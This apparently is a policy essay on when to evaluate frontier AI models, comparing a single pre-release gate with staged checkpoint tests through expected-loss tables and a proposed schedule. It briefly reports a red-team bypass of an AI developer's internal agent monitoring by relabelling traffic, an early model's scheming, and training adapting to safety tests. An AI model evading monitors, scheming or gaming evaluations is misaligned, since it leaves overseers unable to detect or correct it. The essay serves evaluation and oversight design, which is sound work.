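Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's controls as much as on the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that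 it bypassed the monitoring entirely, a flaw that no test of the model alone would have revealed.

These arguments show that harm can come early, but not that earlier capability tests would prevent it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a test. METR recommends security and monitoring alongside earlier tests, and calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure". An early test is useful when its result changes, for example, who can use the model or how well the company guards it.

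Late results are also hard to act on. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". That may make it hard for evaluators to insist on a delay.

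Instead of adding gates, a company could solve this by giving the final testers more time and the power to stop a release. But that would delay every release, even harmless ones, whereas tests on earlier checkpoints can run while training continues.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, goes further. Axios quotes him as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". His claim is plausible for harm from a model that acts against its developer, but too strong for misuse by novices, who usually can't use a model before its release.

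### The case for one strong gate

The final gate tests the model that people will use, while earlier tests may cover a version that is never released. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often it schemed. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later reported that the released model schemed about half as often as the early version when testers gave it no goal and no encouragement, but that there was no significant change when they strongly pushed it towards a goal. Apollo is still unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. The early test may have raised a false alarm about the final product, or it may have found a problem while Anthropic could still reduce it.

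Even a finished model soon changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a test of a fixed model is valid only until the next update. If models start learning continuously from their users, there will be no finished version to test.

A single gate also lets a company concentrate its best people, largest token budgets and hardest tasks on one test. Hard tasks can be expensive. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Few developers would pay that for every checkpoint, and reusing the tasks gives the answers more chances to leak. But early tests can be much cheaper than the final one, so the stages don't have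 to split the budget equally.

More gates mean more false alarms. If each test has a specificity of 0.90 and errors are independent, a harmless model has a 10% chance of a false alarm at one gate and a 27% chance of at least one over three gates. A confirmatory test removes most of these false alarms.

The most serious objection to staged testing is that training can adapt to the tests. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, raises this objection in discussing the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company keeps training until a version passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model is certain to pass most of them, whether or not it is safe.

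Suppose a developer tests up to five versions of a dangerous model, each equally dangerous and each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the test's effective sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.59 even though the test is the same.

The remedy is to keep the release tests separate, so that the training team never sees the questions or uses the results to choose between versions. If a model fails and the developer retrains it, the developer should use new tests for the next attempt and count its attempts. A single gate needs the same protection, because a developer can also retrain and retry after failing it.

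### What each design loses

We can now use the worked example to compare the two designs. Suppose that of 1,000 model generations, 5 cross the threshold by the end of pretraining and another 15 by the start of internal use. The other 980 stay harmless. The screening test has a sensitivity of 0.5 at the end of pretraining, 0.8 before internal use and 0.9 before release, because capabilities are easier to elicit from a more finished model. Its specificity is 0.90 at every stage.

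As before, an undetected dangerous model causes a loss of 1 unit between pretraining and internal use, 10 during internal use and 100 after release. A needless hold causes a loss of 1 unit. The developer then lifts the hold and the model continues. For now, the tests add no loss.

With only the final gate, every early crosser causes the 1 unit and the 10 units, and 10% of them cause another 100, for an average of 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 units each. Later crossers don't cause the first unit, so they average 20.

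With three gates and independent misses, half of the early crossers pass the first gate, a fifth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third. Early crossers therefore average 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.5 units.

The misses could also overlap completely, so that the earlier gates missed every dangerous model that a later gate misses. The shares still undetected after each gate would then be 50%, 20% and 10%, and the average would rise to 12.5 units.

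In the table, the numbers in brackets are the average losses before internal use, during internal use and after release. At the first two gates, the confirmed schedules follow a positive screen with the confirmatory test (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.98) and hold the model only if both are positive. At release, a positive screen alone is enough to hold the model.

| Design | 5 early crossers | 15 later crossers | Needless holds | Total |
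|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One final gate | 5 × (1 + 10 + 10) = 105 | 15 × (10 + 10) = 300 | 98 | 503 |
| Three gates, independent misses | 5 × (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 12.5 | 15 × (2 + 2) = 60 | 295.5 | 368 |
| Three gates, overlapping misses | 5 × (0.5 + 2 + 10) = 62.5 | 15 × (2 + 10) = 180 | 295.5 | 538 |
| Confirmed, independent misses | 5 × (0.575 + 1.84 + 1.84) = 21.3 | 15 × (3.2 + 3.2) = 96 | 102 | 219 |
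| Confirmed, overlapping misses | 5 × (0.575 + 3.2 + 10) = 68.9 | 15 × (3.2 + 10) = 198 | 102 | 369 |

One final gate loses about 0.50 units per generation. Three gates without confirmation lose 0.37 if their misses are independent and 0.54 if they overlap, so whether they beat one gate depends on whether the misses overlap. Confirming the early positives reduces these losses to 0.22 and 0.37, both lower than the loss with one gate.

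Most of the needless holds come from the two early gates. At the end of pretraining, the screen flags 2.5 dangerous models and 99.5 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. Dropping that gate improves the unconfirmed schedule from 0.37 to 0.28 when misses are independent and from 0.54 to 0.44 when they overlap.

### Earlier detection and second chances

Grouping the same losses by when they occur gives the same totals and shows where the savings come from.

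| Design | Harm before release | Harm after release | Needless holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One final gate | 205 | 200 | 98 |
| Three gates, independent misses | 37.5 | 35 | 295.5 |
| Three gates, overlapping misses | 42.5 | 200 | 295.5 |
| Confirmed, independent misses | 60 | 57 | 102 |
| Confirmed, overlapping misses | 67 | 200 | 102 |

Staged testing catches some dangerous models sooner, which reduces the harm before release. It also gives the developer another chance to catch a model that one gate missed, which reduces the harm after release.

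In the confirmed schedule, earlier detection saves 138 units even when the misses overlap completely. The second chances save about 150 more, but only if the misses are independent. A developer that uses the same questions, software and staff at every gate should expect the saving from earlier detection but little from the second chances.

A better final test can't replace earlier detection, because any model it catches has already been used internally. Even a final test that caught every dangerous model would leave a loss of 0.30 per generation, 0.21 of it from harm before release. A single gate would need a sensitivity of about 0.97 to match the confirmed schedule with overlapping misses.

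Stages also make the developer less dependent on one decision under pressure. If managers keen to release overrule a fifth of all positives at the final gate, the loss with one gate rises from 0.50 to 0.84. With the confirmed schedule, the loss rises less, from 0.22 to 0.30 with independent misses and from 0.37 to 0.44 with overlapping ones, because fewer dangerous models reach the final gate.

### If no harm can happen before release

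Some developers may be able to contain a model so well that it does no harm before release. For some hazards, such as misuse by novices, that harm may be negligible anyway. Setting the losses of 1 and 10 units to zero leaves only the losses from harm after release and from needless holds.

| Design | Loss with independent misses | Loss with overlapping misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| One final gate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
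| Three gates, unconfirmed | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Three gates, early positives confirmed | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Without early harm, one gate beats the unconfirmed stages whether the tests' misses are independent or overlap. The confirmed stages beat one gate only if their misses are independent. If the misses overlap, the two tie before counting the cost of the extra tests, which makes one gate better.

### The cost of the tests

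In the earlier example of repeated testing, a screening test counted as 0.01 units and a confirmatory test as 0.2. With those values, testing adds about 0.01 units per generation to the single gate and 0.07 to the confirmed stages. The totals become 0.51 for the single gate and 0.29 to 0.44 for the confirmed stages, so the stages still have the lower total when harm can happen before release.

Almost all of their advantage comes from the gate before internal use. Dropping the pretraining gate from the confirmed schedule raises the loss by 14 units per thousand generations if the misses are independent, and by almost nothing if they overlap. Running that gate adds about 30 units to the total. With only the other two gates, the total is 0.28 to 0.41, the lowest of any design here.

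Whether the pretraining gate is worthwhile depends on how bad an early theft would be. It becomes worthwhile if an undetected dangerous model causes losses of about 9 units before internal use instead of 1, or about 15 if the misses overlap. Losses could easily exceed those figures for a developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to rob. The gate before internal use is much easier to justify. Even with overlapping misses, it is worthwhile if a dangerous model causes losses of more than about 2.6 units in internal use, and the example assumes 10.

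### Other base rates

The next table is still based on one crossing in four happening early, and it leaves out testing costs. In each range, the first figure is for independent misses and the second is for overlapping misses. The last column shows the loss from holding back every model without testing.

| Base rate | One final gate | Three gates, unconfirmed | Three gates, confirmed | Hold every model |
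|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.11–0.12 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.37–0.54 | 0.22–0.37 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 4.13 | 0.98–2.68 | 1.26–2.75 | 0.80 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the three confirmed gates are barely better than one gate, and they are worse once testing costs are included. With those costs, they become better than one gate at a base rate of about 0.5% if the misses are independent and about 1% if they overlap.

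At a base rate of 20%, one gate is by far the worst choice, because most of its losses come from dangerous models already in internal use. Confirming the early positives also stops being worthwhile, since it lets through too many dangerous models. Holding every model beats all the testing schedules at this rate, and starts to do so somewhere between 6% and 16%, depending on how much the misses overlap. A developer in that position should build the safeguards first and use tests to decide whether it can relax them.

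*Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, a paper on factories with imperfect inspections, finds a similar pattern. The best policy at each stage usually, though not always, has one region where the factory should inspect and one where it shouldn't. An AI developer may need two boundaries, one below which crossings are too rare to justify a test and one above which it should hold the model regardless of the test result.

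### A weaker final test

Running early gates can leave less money and staff for the final one. Suppose this lowers the final test's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 in the confirmed schedule. If the tests' misses are independent, the loss rises only from 0.22 to 0.28, because the earlier gates have already caught most of the dangerous models. If the misses overlap, the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.57, which is worse than using a single gate with a sensitivity of 0.9.

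The staged design beats a single final gate only if the sensitivity of its own final gate stays above about 0.83 when the tests' misses overlap, or about 0.40 when they are independent. A developer that doesn't know how much the misses overlap should therefore fund the final gate first and spend what is left on earlier ones.

Training on the release tests could do more damage than a budget cut. If five attempts reduce the final sensitivity to 0.59, as in the earlier calculation, the confirmed schedule with fully overlapping misses loses about 0.81 per generation.

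### When each design wins

One strong final gate is the better choice if any of these conditions holds:

- Crossings are very rare, with a base rate below roughly 0.5% to 1%.
- Little harm can happen before release, and the available tests tend to miss the same models.
- Paying for earlier gates would seriously weaken the final test, and the misses overlap.
- The developer can't confirm early positives, and would hold models after pretraining on the screening result alone.

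Otherwise, the developer should use a confirmed gate before internal use and a stronger gate before release. It should add a gate at the end of pretraining if theft of the model at that point would be very damaging. These conditions apply to each hazard separately, so the same model might need two gates for cyberattacks and one for helping novices with biological weapons.

### A recommended schedule

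This schedule suits a developer with a base rate of around 2% whose staff will use the model before the public does.

| When | What to do | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write down the base rate for each hazard, the expected losses and who can impose a hold. Set aside the budget for the release tests. | If the forecast base rate is above about 6%, build safeguards before testing. |
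| During pretraining | Screen fine-tuned copies each time training computation doubles. | Run a confirmatory test. Hold the model only if that is positive too. |
| During post-training | Run short agent tests every few days in a contained environment, with live monitoring. | Pause the run if staff can't explain the alert, and start the confirmatory test early. |
| Before internal use | Screen the model with the tools and permissions that staff will give it. | Keep it from staff until the confirmatory test is done. Hold it if both tests are positive. |
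| Before release | Run the strongest tests, with questions that the training team has never used. | Hold the model after any positive result. |
| After release | Retest at least every three months, and after any trigger. | Restrict access while confirming the result. |

The events listed earlier, such as a new tool or a user's discovery, trigger retesting. AISI also suggests retesting when a model beats the previous best score on general benchmarks, a trigger that can apply during training as well.

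The gates should also use tests with different weaknesses, such as automated agent tasks before internal use and studies with human experts and novices before release.

Outside evaluators can check whether the company follows its schedule. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence inside the company, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Where this isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. They warn that companies may prepare for a predictable review by choosing which documents to show or influencing how staff behave. Random spot checks would make that harder, but arranging security and staff at short notice could be expensive.

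Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an early attempt. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models trying to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal deployment, and can publish the conditions and limits of their work. The pilot studies how models behave, so it supplements scheduled capability tests but doesn't replace them.

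### Signs that the schedule is failing

A developer can watch for several warning signs:

- **Planted abilities pass too often.** If the developer puts 100 models with hidden abilities through the last two gates, about 3 should pass both if the misses are independent, and about 10 if they overlap completely. A result near 10 means that the developer needs a different kind of test.
- **Too many models test positive.** The screen before internal use should flag about 11% of generations. Three flags in a row would happen less than once in 600 times if generations were independent, so the base rate has probably risen or the specificity has fallen.
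- **Scores differ between old and new questions.** A model that looks harmless on tests used during training but dangerous on fresh ones has probably adapted to the old tests.
- **A later test or a user finds an ability that was already there.** The developer should rerun the new test on saved checkpoints to find out which gate missed it.
- **Testers lose time.** If the final tests shrink from weeks to days, the developer can no longer assume that they are as sensitive as before.
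- **Positive results change nothing.** Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight. The same is true of a company's own tests.

If one of these signs appears, the developer should give less weight to its recent negative results and retest the models already in use, starting with those that have the widest access.
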